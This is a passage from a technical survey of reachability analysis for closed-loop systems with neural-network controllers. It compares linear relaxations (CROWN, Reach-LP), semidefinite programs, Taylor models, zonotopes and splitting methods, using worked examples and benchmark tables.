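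The reason is that the largest next state comes from x = 1, where the first neuron is active. A lower line of slope 1 is exact there, while a line of slope 0 allows y₁ to be zero and so removes the braking. The result with slopes of 0 is what the plant would do with no control at all, and the set then grows by 10% at every step:

| Step | Exact | Intervals | Slopes of 0 | Slopes chosen by area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
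| 1 | [−0.700, 0.500] | [−1.700, 1.500] | [−1.100, 1.100] | [−0.700, 0.500] |
| 2 | [−0.490, 0.250] | [−2.770, 2.330] | [−1.210, 1.210] | [−0.490, 0.550] |
| 3 | [−0.343, 0.125] | [−4.445, 3.671] | [−1.331, 1.331] | [−0.539, 0.275] |
| 4 | [−0.240, 0.063] | [−7.092, 5.816] | [−1.464, 1.464] | [−0.377, 0.303] |

Slopes of 1 give the exact set at every step. CROWN's area rule also gives slopes of 1 at the first step, because z_max equals |z_min| for both neurons. At the second step the set extends further below zero than above it, so the rule gives the first neuron slope 0, and the upper end is 0.55 instead of 0.25. The area rule sets the slope for each neuron separately, regardless of which end of the range matters for the plant.

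### Reach-SDP: tighter and slower

Quadratic constraints can describe a ReLU more closely than two lines. Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Reach-SDP*, start from the fact that y = max(0, z) holds exactly when

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y(y − z) = 0

The equation forces y to be either 0 or z. They also add a constraint for each pair of neurons i and j, which expresses that the slope of a ReLU between any two points is between 0 and 1:

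(yⱼ − yᵢ)² ≤ (yⱼ − yᵢ)(zⱼ − zᵢ)

The current set has a quadratic description too. For instance, the interval [−1, 1] satisfies 1 − x² ≥ 0.

To prove that a x(t+1) never exceeds some number b, the method multiplies these constraints by suitable numbers and adds them up, so that b − a x(t+1) becomes a sum of terms that cannot be negative. For the running example on [−1, 1] and b = 0.5, one such sum is

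0.5 − x(t+1) = 0.6(y₁ − x) + 0.25(1 − x²) + 0.25(1 − x − 0.8y₂)² + 0.24y₂² − 0.4y₂(y₂ + x)

The first term is not negative because y₁ ≥ x, and the second because x is in [−1, 1]. The next two are squares with positive factors, so they are not negative either. The last is zero because y₂ is always either 0 or −x. So x(t+1) is at most 0.5, which is the exact maximum, and getting this bound didn't require choosing a slope.

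Finding the multipliers and the smallest b is a *semidefinite program*, a convex optimisation problem in which a matrix of unknowns must have no eigenvalues of the wrong sign. Because the problem is convex, a solver can find the best multipliers for the whole network together. The result is still an outer approximation, since a true bound may have no proof of this quadratic form. The method takes a lot of computing time because the matrix has a row for every state variable and every neuron, and each facet needs its own program. A single program can instead find a small ellipsoid around the next set, which Hu and colleagues recommend in higher dimensions, where good facet directions are hard to guess.

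Their first test was a double integrator controlled by a network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons. Using eight facets, they proved that every trajectory starting with position in [2.5, 3] and velocity in [−0.25, 0.25] comes within 0.25 of zero in both variables after six steps, without exceeding the speed limit of 1. The second test was a six-dimensional quadrotor model controlled by a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. They used ellipsoids to verify a reach-avoid property over ten steps, or one second of flight.

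### The 2021 comparison

Everett and colleagues compared their linear method, Reach-LP, with Reach-SDP on the same double integrator. The network had two hidden layers of five neurons and was trained on 2,420 samples from a model predictive controller. They also compared two methods that first bounded the control input by an interval and then accounted for the plant dynamics. The error in the table is the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around the simulated states, minus 1.

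| Method | Time in seconds | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Control interval from CROWN | 0.023 | 654,556 |
| Control interval refined by simulation-guided splitting | 0.888 | 70,218 |
| Reach-LP | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, initial set in 16 pieces | 0.263 | 34 |
| Reach-SDP | 42.57 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, initial set in 16 pieces | 670.26 | 12 |

The methods in the first and third rows both use CROWN and take about the same time, but keeping the control as a function of the state makes the error about 400 times smaller.

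The main result, a fivefold reduction in conservativeness in 150 times less computing time, compares Reach-LP with splitting of the initial set to Reach-SDP without it. When neither method split the set, Reach-LP was about 2,500 times faster (the table's caption gives 4,000), but its error was nearly eight times larger. When both split it into 16 pieces, Reach-LP was again about 2,500 times faster, with an error almost three times larger. Reach-SDP therefore gave tighter sets when both methods used the same number of pieces, but Reach-LP was fast enough to split the initial set and still finish sooner than Reach-SDP without splitting.

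Even an error of 34 means that the computed set has 35 times the area of the box around the samples, so it is about six times as wide in each direction on average. Simulations can miss reachable states, so the true error may be somewhat lower.

An earlier version of the comparison, *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021), instead reported a tenfold reduction in conservativeness in half the time. It also compared split Reach-LP with unsplit Reach-SDP. The earlier version called a linear-programming solver for every facet, while the later one used the closed formula for boxes, which gives identical sets about 13 times faster on the double integrator and 22 times faster on a quadrotor. Reach-SDP took 20 seconds in the earlier version and 43 in the later one, at almost the same error, so none of these ratios is precise.

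The earlier paper also tested whether each combination's errors were small enough to prove that the position stays below 0.35 and that both state variables end within 0.25 of zero after five steps. Reach-LP without splitting failed, and the other three combinations succeeded.

Reach-LP's speed advantage over Reach-SDP grows with network depth. On networks with one to ten hidden layers of five neurons each, Everett and colleagues found that Reach-LP always took less than 0.75 seconds, while Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds at ten layers. Adding facets to the outer approximations makes them tighter, but the runtime grows in proportion to the number of facets.

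The remaining experiments in the later paper show how far the linear method reaches:

| System | Computation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, 6 states, two hidden layers of 32 neurons | 12 steps (1.2 seconds of flight), with and without sensor and plant noise | 0.11 seconds |
| Model of part of the International Space Station, 270 states, 3 control inputs | reachable sets for all 270 states | about 25 seconds |

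For the space station model, the paper plots only two of the 270 state variables and reports no error values, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the method is fast than that its bounds are tight. An extension to polynomial plants was tested for six steps on an oscillator with a cubic spring force. The resulting sets contained all the samples but were relatively loose. Everett and colleagues also ran the analysis one step backwards from a target set for the double integrator, and found that a finer grid left fewer gaps in the result.

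### Optimising the slopes with the plant included

The closed-loop step can use any method that returns affine bounds on the network, so better relaxations improve it. The main improvement is to optimise the lower slopes rather than fix them by a rule. *Fast and Complete* (2020) does this by treating the slopes as adjustable parameters, an approach now known as α-CROWN. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so an optimiser can search that range and stop at any time without invalidating the proof.

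*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) summarises the procedure. Each round computes the bound, finds how it changes with each slope, adjusts the slopes slightly to tighten it, and resets any slope that has left the range from 0 to 1. A round requires one full backward pass through the network.

In the running example, this corrects the second step of the area rule. The upper end of the computed set at that step is 0.55 − 0.3α₁, so the optimiser raises α₁ to 1 and recovers the exact value of 0.25.

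What the optimiser tightens is important. Suppose it looks only at the network and tries to narrow the range of the control on [−1, 1]. From the bounds above, that range is

[−0.6 − 0.4α₂, 0.4 + 0.6α₁]

The best slopes for this purpose are both 0, which give the exact control range. But they are the worst possible slopes for the closed loop, where they bound the next state by [−1.1, 1.1]. Slopes of 1 widen the control range to [−1, 1] but make the next reachable set exact. The optimiser therefore has to tighten a bound on the next state rather than the control range.

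The 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues describes how to use the verifier α,β-CROWN, which builds on α-CROWN, for control problems. The user writes the plant and the controller as one *computation graph*, a chart of elementary operations and the values that flow between them. The backward pass starts at the next state and goes through the plant before it reaches the network. A linear plant is an affine operation, so its relaxation is exact, and the sign rule of Everett and colleagues follows from the usual treatment of positive and negative weights.

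With several control inputs, one graph can also give tighter bounds than relaxing each input separately. Suppose a plant adds two inputs, u₁ = ReLU(x) and u₂ = −ReLU(x), so their sum is always zero. On [−1, 1], separate upper bounds are 0.5 + 0.5x for u₁ and −αx for u₂, and no choice of α brings the bound on the sum below 0.5. In a single graph, the neuron's two weights cancel before any relaxation, and the bound is exactly zero.

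For reachability, α,β-CROWN returns a box around the next states, which is the input set for the following step. Li and colleagues compare the running time of one bound computation to that of a backward pass in training. When a set is split, graphics processors can handle tens of thousands of the pieces at once. The same computation graph can contain products and sines, so the approach extends to nonlinear plants. CROWN-Reach applies CROWN bounds to continuous-time plants.

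According to *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026), α,β-CROWN won the competition for neural network verifiers every year from 2021 to 2025. The paper proposes relaxations that certify more cases than α-CROWN for smooth activation functions such as GELU, but are slower to start.

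## How are nonlinear and continuous-time plants handled?

Most physical plants are nonlinear and change continuously over time. A car's position, for example, depends on the cosine of its heading. A differential equation dx/dt = f(x, u) describes such a plant. The equation usually has no closed-form solution, so the verifier has to enclose the plant's motion as well as the network's output.

### Alternating between network and plant

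Under sample-and-hold control, the verifier can treat the two in turn. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, set out the usual loop. For a control period that starts with the set of states X, it does the following:

1. Compute a set U that contains the network's output for every state in X.
2. Enclose every solution of dx/dt = f(x, u) that starts in X and keeps a constant u from U until the next sample. The result is a *flowpipe*, a chain of sets that each cover a short stretch of time.
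3. Take the end of the flowpipe as the new X.

Because the flowpipe has no gaps in time, the proof also covers the states between samples.

Any U that contains all the outputs gives a correct proof, but a box does not record which control goes with which state. In the running example, this widened [0.45, 0.55] to [0.33, 0.67] after one step, and even solving the differential equation exactly would not prevent it.

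*Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference* (Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2019) compares two ways to represent the network's output on a benchmark called TORA, in which a network with 300 neurons drives a rotating arm on a spring-mounted cart. Each of the four state variables starts in an interval only 0.01 wide. When the network step passed on just a range of outputs, the error became unmanageable after two control periods. Passing on a polynomial in the state instead gave a tight flowpipe for 20 periods. The range version also failed on all the paper's other benchmarks.

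### Taylor models

The polynomial is part of a *Taylor model*, a pair (p, I) of a polynomial p over a box of variables and an interval I. The model encloses a function g if g(s) lies in p(s) + I for every s in the box. To add two Taylor models, one adds their polynomials and their intervals. To multiply them, one multiplies the polynomials and moves any terms whose degree is too high into the interval. If the state and the control are both polynomials in the same variables, their effects can cancel before a range is computed.

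In the running example, write the initial state as x = 1 + 0.1s with s in [−1, 1]. The network's output is then u = −0.6 − 0.06s, with no error. Take the continuous plant dx/dt = ln(1.1)·(x + 10u), and let τ be the time since the sample. A Taylor model for the state throughout the period is

(1 + 0.1s)(1 − 0.4766τ − 0.0227τ²) + [−0.001, 0.001]

At τ = 1 its range is [0.449, 0.552], very close to the true [0.45, 0.55].

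For a nonlinear plant, a tool has to find such an enclosure without knowing the solution. It rewrites the differential equation as an integral:

x(τ) = x(0) + ∫ f(x, u) dτ

The tool substitutes a rough polynomial for x into the right-hand side to get a better polynomial, and repeats this a few times to get p. It then picks a trial interval I and substitutes p + I into the right-hand side. If the result lies inside p + I, so does the true solution. Otherwise, the tool tries a larger interval or a shorter time step.

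### Fitting a polynomial to the network

A ReLU network has kinks where its regions meet, so it has no Taylor series there. Sherlock, a tool by Dutta and colleagues, instead evaluates the network at sample states in X and fits a polynomial by least squares. A good fit at the samples does not guarantee a good fit between them, so the tool still has to bound the error over all of X.

Maximising the difference between a ReLU network and a polynomial is a mixed-integer problem with nonlinear terms, which solvers cannot handle even for tiny networks. Sherlock instead approximates the polynomial with a piecewise-linear function to within a chosen tolerance, then uses a mixed-integer linear program to bound the difference between that function and the network. Adding the tolerance to this bound gives the error interval.

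For one set of TORA states, 0.1 wide in each variable, the fitted polynomial's error was at most 0.018. The polynomial was almost linear, with every quadratic coefficient below 0.001. Nine of the ten benchmarks with two to four state variables took between 6 and 58 seconds each. The tenth, a simple car model, took 18 minutes, 98% of it spent on the differential equation rather than the network. Dutta and colleagues say the method does poorly on large initial sets, which low-degree polynomials fit badly, and on plants whose trajectories spread apart before they converge.

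ReachNN uses *Bernstein polynomials*, which need only the network's values on a grid. For one input, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the Bernstein polynomial of degree d is

B(x) = Σ π(k/d) · C(d, k) · x^k (1 − x)^(d−k), summed over k = 0, …, d

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from d. This works for any network with a Lipschitz constant, whatever its activation functions.

In the running example on [−1, 1], the network outputs 0.4, 0 and −0.6 at the states −1, 0 and 1. The Bernstein polynomial of degree 2 through these values is

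B(x) = −0.05 − 0.5x − 0.05x²

The true output lies between B(x) and B(x) + 0.05. With that error interval, the computed range for the next state 1.1x + u is [−0.70, 0.55], while the exact range is [−0.70, 0.50].

Proving the error bound takes the most computation. In the example, a general theorem about Bernstein polynomials gives a bound of 0.42, more than eight times the true maximum error. Huang and colleagues therefore also cut X into small cells and measure the difference between the network and the polynomial at the centre of each. To this they add L times the cell's diagonal, because the network and the polynomial can each change by at most L times half the diagonal between the centre and a corner. With 100 cells, the bound in the example is 0.061.

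The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. On one ReLU benchmark with two state variables, ReachNN took 3,184 seconds and Sherlock took 41. But ReachNN verified controllers that mix ReLU and tanh neurons, which Sherlock's method did not cover.

### One ReLU layer with zonotopes

A tool can enclose one neuron at a time instead of fitting the whole network. Zonotopes, the sets c + Gξ introduced earlier with hybrid zonotopes, suit this because a weight matrix multiplies c and G directly. Each factor in ξ represents the same quantity from one layer to the next, so the set still records how each output depends on the state.

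An undecided neuron needs an enclosure that is affine in z. The zonotope method uses a band between two parallel lines:

y = λz + μ + μξ_new, with λ = z_max/(z_max − z_min) and μ = −z_max z_min / (2(z_max − z_min))

The new factor ξ_new ranges from −1 to 1 and accounts for the error. (Kochdumper and colleagues print the same band with the lower and upper error limits exchanged.)

For the running example on [−1, 1], set x = ξ₁. Both neurons are undecided, with λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25:

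- y₁ = 0.25 + 0.5ξ₁ + 0.25ξ₂
- y₂ = 0.25 − 0.5ξ₁ + 0.25ξ₃
- u = −0.6y₁ + 0.4y₂ = −0.05 − 0.5ξ₁ − 0.15ξ₂ + 0.1ξ₃

Adding 1.1ξ₁ gives a next state of −0.05 + 0.6ξ₁ − 0.15ξ₂ + 0.1ξ₃, whose range is [−0.9, 0.8]. A linear relaxation gives the same result if both lower lines have slope 0.5. Other slopes can give a tighter range, but a zonotope requires the lower and upper lines to be parallel.

### The same layer with polynomial zonotopes

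A *polynomial zonotope* also allows powers and products of factors. It contains all points of the form

c + Σᵢ (α₁^E₁ᵢ · α₂^E₂ᵢ · …) Gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼ Hⱼ

where every α and β ranges from −1 to 1, the exponents E are whole numbers, and Gᵢ and Hⱼ are vectors. An α may appear in several terms, while each β appears in only one. Such a set can be curved, and applying a polynomial to it gives another polynomial zonotope.

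Kochdumper and colleagues use this to replace each undecided neuron by a quadratic function plus an error interval. One of their choices is the quadratic that is zero and flat at z_min and equals z_max at z_max. On [−1, 1] it is 0.25(z + 1)², and ReLU(z) lies between 0 and 0.25 below it. This band is half as wide as the zonotope's. With x = α, the next state in the running example is

−0.025 + 0.6α − 0.05α² + 0.075β₁ + 0.05β₂

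Its exact range is [−0.8, 0.65]. Computing exact ranges of polynomial zonotopes for every neuron is too slow, so the method uses a quick formula that treats α² as independent of α. That formula gives [−0.8, 0.7].

| Enclosure of the network on [−1, 1] | Next state |
|---|---|
| Box | [−1.7, 1.5] |
| Zonotope | [−0.9, 0.8] |
| Polynomial zonotope | [−0.8, 0.65] |
| Bernstein polynomial with its true error | [−0.7, 0.55] |
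| Linear relaxation with both slopes at 1 | [−0.7, 0.5] |
| Exact | [−0.7, 0.5] |

The Bernstein polynomial does better than the polynomial zonotope because it approximates the whole network at once. The two neurons' errors enter the control with opposite signs and partly cancel, but the polynomial zonotope method handles each neuron separately and adds the sizes of their errors. The linear relaxation is exact in this small example, but reachable sets in several state variables are often curved, and a single pair of affine bounds cannot follow a curve closely.

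Approximating activation functions with quadratics makes the set representation grow with each layer, because squaring a polynomial produces a product for every pair of its terms. Tools limit this growth by merging terms, or by using quadratic approximations in the first layers and linear ones in the rest.

### Joining the network's set to the plant's

A good enclosure of the network helps only if the analysis preserves the dependency between the plant's state and the network's output through the plant step. JuliaReach, a verification package written in Julia, uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant, and has to convert between them in every control period. In *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021) found that naive conversion loses dependency information each time, and that the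 accumulated error quickly makes the result useless.

Two techniques limit the error from converting zonotopes to Taylor models. The first converts a zonotope exactly if it has a suitable structure. For example, if some generators are parallel to the axes and there are as many other generators as variables, the others become a linear polynomial and the axis-parallel ones become its error interval. The second keeps the state's Taylor model from the previous period and updates only the control inputs. Enclosing a Taylor model in a zonotope still loses dependencies, which Kochdumper and colleagues blame for JuliaReach's slower results.

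CORA, a MATLAB tool, avoids the conversion by using polynomial zonotopes on both sides. It treats the control as an extra state variable that stays constant during the period:

dx/dt = f(x, u), du/dt = 0

The starting set for this larger system must contain pairs (x, u). CORA computes the set of controls from the set of states, so both use the same factors α. Stacking the two descriptions therefore keeps each state paired with its own control, as with star sets. CORA then encloses the flow, approximating f by a polynomial with an error bound, and drops u at the end of the period.

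Kochdumper and colleagues compared this with published times for other tools on ReLU controllers:

| Benchmark | Sherlock | JuliaReach | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 30 s | 2,040 s | 13 s |
| Simple car model | 526 s | 93 s | 3 s |
| Airplane, 12 state variables | not verified | 29 s | 7 s |
| Adaptive cruise control | 4 s | 1 s | 2 s |

The times for Sherlock and JuliaReach come from an earlier paper, so differences between computers may account for some of the gaps.

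For discrete-time plants, *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) preserves the link between the plant and the network by giving each source of uncertainty its own symbol. It expresses both the plant and the network as affine functions of these symbols plus error terms, and it caps the number of independent symbols to limit the computation in each step.

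CROWN-Reach starts from the linear bounds that CROWN computes for the network. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how it combines these bounds symbolically with Taylor models from Flow\*, the flowpipe tool that Sherlock and ReachNN also use. A paper on the algorithm is still in preparation, but the running example shows one way to make such a combination. On [−1, 1], with both lower slopes at 1, the bounds are

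−0.3 − 0.7x ≤ u ≤ 0.2 − 0.8x

Every control between them has the form

u = −0.05 − 0.75x + r(0.25 − 0.05x), with r in [−1, 1]

This is a polynomial in x and the new variable r, so it fits directly into a Taylor model. The next state is −0.05 + 0.35x + r(0.25 − 0.05x), which gives the exact range [−0.7, 0.5]. Replacing the last term with a constant interval would be simpler, but that interval would have to be [−0.3, 0.3], which would raise the upper bound of the range to 0.6.

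### Piecewise-linear enclosures of the plant

Another approach keeps the network exact and approximates only the plant. Suppose a discrete-time plant contains the term x² with x in [0, 1]. Two chords bound it from above and two tangents bound it from below:

- for x ≤ 0.5: 0.5x − 0.0625 ≤ x² ≤ 0.5x
- for x ≥ 0.5: 1.5x − 0.5625 ≤ x² ≤ 1.5x − 0.5

The gap between the bounds is 0.0625, and doubling the number of pieces divides it by four. Sines and other functions of one variable can be bounded similarly. A product of two variables can be written in terms of squares, because xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4.

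One mixed-integer program then combines the pieces with the network's constraints, as for a piecewise-affine plant. The tool OVERT belongs to this family. In *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) describe OVERT's method as sound piecewise-linear overapproximation.

Each piece adds a 0–1 variable at every step, so a tighter enclosure can make the search slower. A continuous plant also has to be turned into a discrete one first. Sasaki and colleagues give the simplest rule, the forward Euler method:

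x(k+1) = x(k) + f(x(k), u(k)) Δt

In the running example with Δt = 1, this rule gives a slope of 0.523 for positive states, and the true flow gives 0.5. A proof about the Euler version therefore applies to the physical system only if it also bounds the discretisation error.

### Chebyshev polynomials in place of Taylor polynomials

A verifier needs a good approximation over a whole set, but a Taylor polynomial matches a function at only one point. Its error away from that point can be large even for smooth functions. For example, the denominator of the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is zero at the complex numbers ±iπ, so the sigmoid's Taylor series around 0 diverges at distances greater than π. A Chebyshev approximation matches the function at points spread over the whole interval. For the sigmoid, whose values lie between 0 and 1, Xie and Alanwar found a maximum error on [−4, 4] of 3.46 with the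 Taylor polynomial of degree 10 and 0.00044 with the Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree.

One study tested Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials in the same polynomial-zonotope method, enlarging the initial set until the analysis failed. For TORA with a sigmoid controller, the Taylor version worked up to 76.2 times the published width and the Chebyshev version up to 102.2 times. For a tanh controller, the limits were 108 and 181 times, respectively. At the published width, the two versions agreed to eight digits.

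With a ReLU controller, replacing Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev polynomials made no difference, and the ratio between the two versions' limits was 1.000. A system with a ReLU network can benefit from the change only through its plant, and the two versions give identical sets for polynomial plants. For an oscillator whose damping contains 1/(1 + x²), the Chebyshev version handled initial sets 1.11 to 1.22 times as wide as the Taylor version did. In one test it completed all 100 steps, while the Taylor version failed at step 17.

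Part of the advantage in the first experiments came from comparing against a Taylor version with loose error bounds. When Xie and Alanwar tightened those bounds, the ratios for these closed loops fell from 1.33–1.38 to 1.09–1.22. Their proofs cover only the discrete-time map that a simulator computes. Extending them to the differential equation would require an additional error term at every step.

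### Controllers that act continuously

Some analyses drop the hold and let the control follow the state at every instant, so that dx/dt = f(x, π(x)). This changes the system, so a proof for continuous feedback does not apply to a sampled controller. In the running example, continuous feedback multiplies a positive state by 0.62 per unit of time, instead of 0.5 under sample-and-hold. The controller u = −2.2x drives the state quickly to zero when it acts continuously, but under sample-and-hold it multiplies the state by −1.1 in each period, so the state alternates in sign and grows in magnitude.

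Sampling very often does not make verification easier. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, studied an aircraft that taxis along a runway using camera images, which a second network generates. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and looked for cells from which the aircraft provably stays on the runway.

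| Control updates | Cells verified |
|---|---|
| 1 per second | 90% |
| 2 per second | 89% |
| 10 per second | 76% |
| 100 per second | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |
| Continuous, with wider error bounds | 83% |

A faster controller needs more analysis steps for the same stretch of time, and each step adds approximation error. Their continuous method avoids this by replacing the network near each cell with an affine function plus a bounded error:

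π(x) = Kx + k + w, with w between two fixed limits

This leaves an ordinary differential equation with a disturbance, whose solutions CORA can enclose. The affine function is valid only in a certain region, which has to be chosen before the trajectories are known. The method simulates some trajectories, draws a region around their start and end points, enlarges it, and fits the function there. If the computed flowpipe leaves the region, the method enlarges the region and starts again.

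The limits on w also need a proof, but that proof is incomplete. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues used two network verifiers, α,β-CROWN and nnenum, to check the limits. Neither tool could decide about 80% of the cells, even with a 12-hour time limit for α,β-CROWN. Most of the remaining checks succeeded, but a few found errors about 5% beyond the limits. The last row of the table shows the result after widening the limits by 10%. Both continuous figures therefore depend on limits that remain unproved for most cells.

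The tool immrax handles continuous feedback with an *embedding system*, which has two variables for each state variable, one for the lower end of its range and one for the upper end. Sasaki and colleagues explain that a single trajectory of this larger system gives an outer approximation of the original system's reachable set. This works because a trajectory can leave a box only through one of its faces, so it is enough for the upper end of each range to rise at least as fast as any state on the upper face, and for the lower end to fall at least as fast as any state on the lower face. If the state is a position and a velocity, for instance, the upper end of the position range moves at the highest velocity in the box. Computing these rates requires bounds on the network, which CROWN supplies.

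In the running example, the embedding system has two variables, and each obeys the original equation. Starting from the interval [0.9, 1.1], they give the exact interval [0.559, 0.683] after one unit of time. With more state variables, a box ignores how they depend on one another. A second algorithm in immrax therefore follows polytopes around a central trajectory. Both algorithms run on graphics processors and let a training procedure compute how the bounds change with the network's weights. But immrax does not support sample-and-hold, so on benchmarks with a sampled controller it analyses the continuous version.

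## Why do the computed sets grow too large, and what shrinks them?

Four kinds of error add unreachable states to an outer approximation, and all four get worse as the set gets wider.

Relaxing an undecided neuron leaves a gap between the lines and the ReLU. At z = 0 the upper line lies above the ReLU by z_max|z_min|/(z_max − z_min), which is 0.5 for inputs in [−1, 1] and 0.25 for inputs in [−0.5, 0.5].

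Enclosing a nonlinear plant between linear bounds leaves a similar gap. For the term x² on an interval of width w, the chord lies w²/4 above the tangent parallel to it.

Storing the set as a box discards how the state variables depend on each other. Suppose every state lies on the segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1), so x₁ + x₂ is always zero. Over the smallest box containing this segment, the sum ranges from −2 to 2.

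Finally, most tools enclose the set in a simple shape at every step, so they lose precision each time. That alone can make a proof fail, even if the plant is linear and no neuron is undecided.

### A rotating square

One example is a closed loop that rotates the state by 45 degrees around the origin at each step, as happens with the position and suitably scaled velocity of a mass on a spring. The initial set is the square from −1 to 1 in both variables, and the verifier replaces each rotated set with the smallest box around it.

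| Step | Half-width of the box around the true set | Half-width of the computed box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 16 |

After eight steps the true set is back where it began, but the computed box is 16 times as wide and has 256 times the area. Researchers call this growth the *wrapping effect*.

If a linear map M is applied to a box with half-widths ε, the smallest box containing the image has half-widths |M|ε, where |M| contains the absolute values of the entries of M. Boxing at every step therefore gives half-widths |M|^t ε after t steps, while boxing only at the end gives |M^t| ε. In the example, every entry of M has absolute value 0.707, so boxing at every step multiplies the half-widths by 1.41 each time. Boxing only after the eighth step leaves them unchanged, because M⁸ is the identity matrix.

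The wrapping effect can also make a stable loop look unstable. If the controller shrinks the square by 20% per step as well as turning it, after eight steps the true set is 0.17 times its original width, but the computed box is 2.7 times its original width and still growing.

Other shapes avoid the problem in this example. A polytope with eight facet directions, 45 degrees apart, represents the rotated square exactly. A zonotope does too, because a linear map only multiplies its centre and generators. But good facet directions are hard to choose when the rotation depends on the state. A zonotope gains a generator for every undecided neuron, so tools eventually have to merge generators, which enlarges the set.

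In *TTT*, Sidrane and Tumova (2024) test how boxing affects the size of the computed sets for a simple car model. Their analysis encodes the ReLU network exactly in a mixed-integer program, so neuron relaxation adds no error, and it encloses the plant in tight piecewise-linear bounds. With a new box at every step, the total volume of the computed sets was 37.7 times that of boxes around a million simulated samples. Boxing less often reduced the ratio to 3.89.

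### How the errors feed on each other

An enlarged set makes the next step's relaxations looser, and those enlarge the set further. Suppose that one step of a closed loop halves the width of any set, and that enclosing the plant's curvature adds w²/4. The computed width then follows

w(t+1) = w(t)/2 + w(t)²/4

At w = 2 the two effects balance. Over ten steps, a computed width of 1.9 falls to 0.28, while one of 2.1 grows to about 188, although the true set shrinks in both cases. A set that is only slightly too wide can therefore make an analysis fail, and a modest refinement early on can prevent this.

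Neurons can have a similar threshold. If the true set lies just to one side of a neuron's kink, a little extra width makes the computed set cross the kink, and relaxing the neuron then adds more error.

### Splitting the initial set

Splitting divides the initial set into pieces, computes the reachable set from each piece separately, and takes the union of the results. Smaller pieces leave fewer neurons undecided, reduce the error from the plant's curvature, and lose less precision when enclosed in boxes, which is why splitting helped Reach-LP so much on the double integrator.

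For the rotating square, a k by k grid of pieces gives a union with half-width 1 + 15/k after eight steps. With 225 pieces the half-width is 2, compared with 16 for a single piece. Getting within 10% of the true value of 1 takes 22,500 pieces. Two independent rotating squares, with four state variables, would need about 500 million pieces for the same accuracy.

This exponential growth with the number of state variables is the main drawback of splitting. In *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober and How (2024) verified a robot that drives at constant speed past two round obstacles. Its state has only three variables, two for position and one for heading. Splitting worked with a grid of 6 × 6 × 18 pieces, which they found by trial and error. Over 52 steps, this required 33,696 set computations, took 540 seconds and used all 32 GB of the computer's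 memory.

A uniform grid also splits regions where the bounds are already good. Everett and colleagues adapted a method that uses simulation to find where splitting will help:

1. Simulate random starting states and draw a box around the samples at each step.
2. Compute outer approximations for the whole initial set.
3. Select the piece whose computed sets extend furthest beyond the sample boxes.
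4. If its sets lie inside the sample boxes at every step, keep them. Otherwise, cut the piece in half and compute new sets for both halves.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no pieces remain or time runs out.

A piece that stays inside the sample boxes need not be split again, because splitting it could not shrink the overall box. The procedure can stop at any time and still give a valid result, because the pieces together always cover the entire initial set.

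Other tools use the network's gradient to choose the direction of each cut. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* instead uses the symbols that link the computed sets to the starting states.

### Branch and bound

A safety proof needs a tight set only where a loose one would touch the unsafe set. *Branch and bound* uses this to avoid unnecessary splits. It computes a bound for a piece and discards the piece if the bound proves it safe. Otherwise, it looks for an actual unsafe trajectory, and if it finds none, it splits the piece and repeats the process on each part. *ReachLipBnB* (2022) applied this to linear plants with neural network controllers, using Lipschitz constants to bound each piece.

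A split can divide the set of states or fix an undecided neuron. Fixing a neuron creates one subproblem with z ≥ 0 and another with z ≤ 0. If a network has many inputs but few undecided neurons, fixing neurons may require far fewer splits than dividing the input set.

The bounds must also use the new condition on z. In the running example on [−1, 1], fixing the first neuron as active means that x ≥ 0. The next state is then 0.5x + 0.4y₂, where y₂ is the output of the second neuron. Since y₂ is never negative, the next state is at least 0.5x, which is at least 0 when x ≥ 0. Minimizing 0.5x over the whole interval, without this condition, gives a lower bound of only −0.5.

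β-CROWN, an extension of CROWN, includes the condition by means of a multiplier β ≥ 0. Because βx cannot be negative when x ≥ 0, the next state is also at least 0.5x − βx. With β = 0.5 this lower bound is zero everywhere, which is the exact minimum on the piece. Every non-negative β gives a valid bound, so an optimiser can adjust β together with the slopes of the relaxation.

The order of the splits strongly affects the running time. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) summarises the usual rules for choosing which neuron to split next. A fast rule estimates from the existing bounds how much each split would help. A slower one uses this estimate to make a shortlist, computes new bounds for every neuron on it, and picks the best. Zhang and Xu's cap on the number of exactly represented neurons in their hybrid zonotopes serves a similar purpose.

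### Bounding several steps together

A verifier can avoid the wrapping effect by computing the state several steps ahead from an earlier set, without boxing the sets in between. It chains copies of the plant and the network into one computation graph and carries the bounds back through the whole graph. For the rotating square, one joint bound over eight steps uses M⁸ and returns the original square exactly.

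*Symbolic* reachability bounds several steps jointly, while *concrete* reachability bounds one step at a time. *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems* (Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab, 2022) bounds the whole unrolled system at once because step-by-step analysis compounds its errors. The neurons and the plant still need relaxations at every step, and joint bounds reduce the relaxation errors only indirectly, by keeping the sets smaller.

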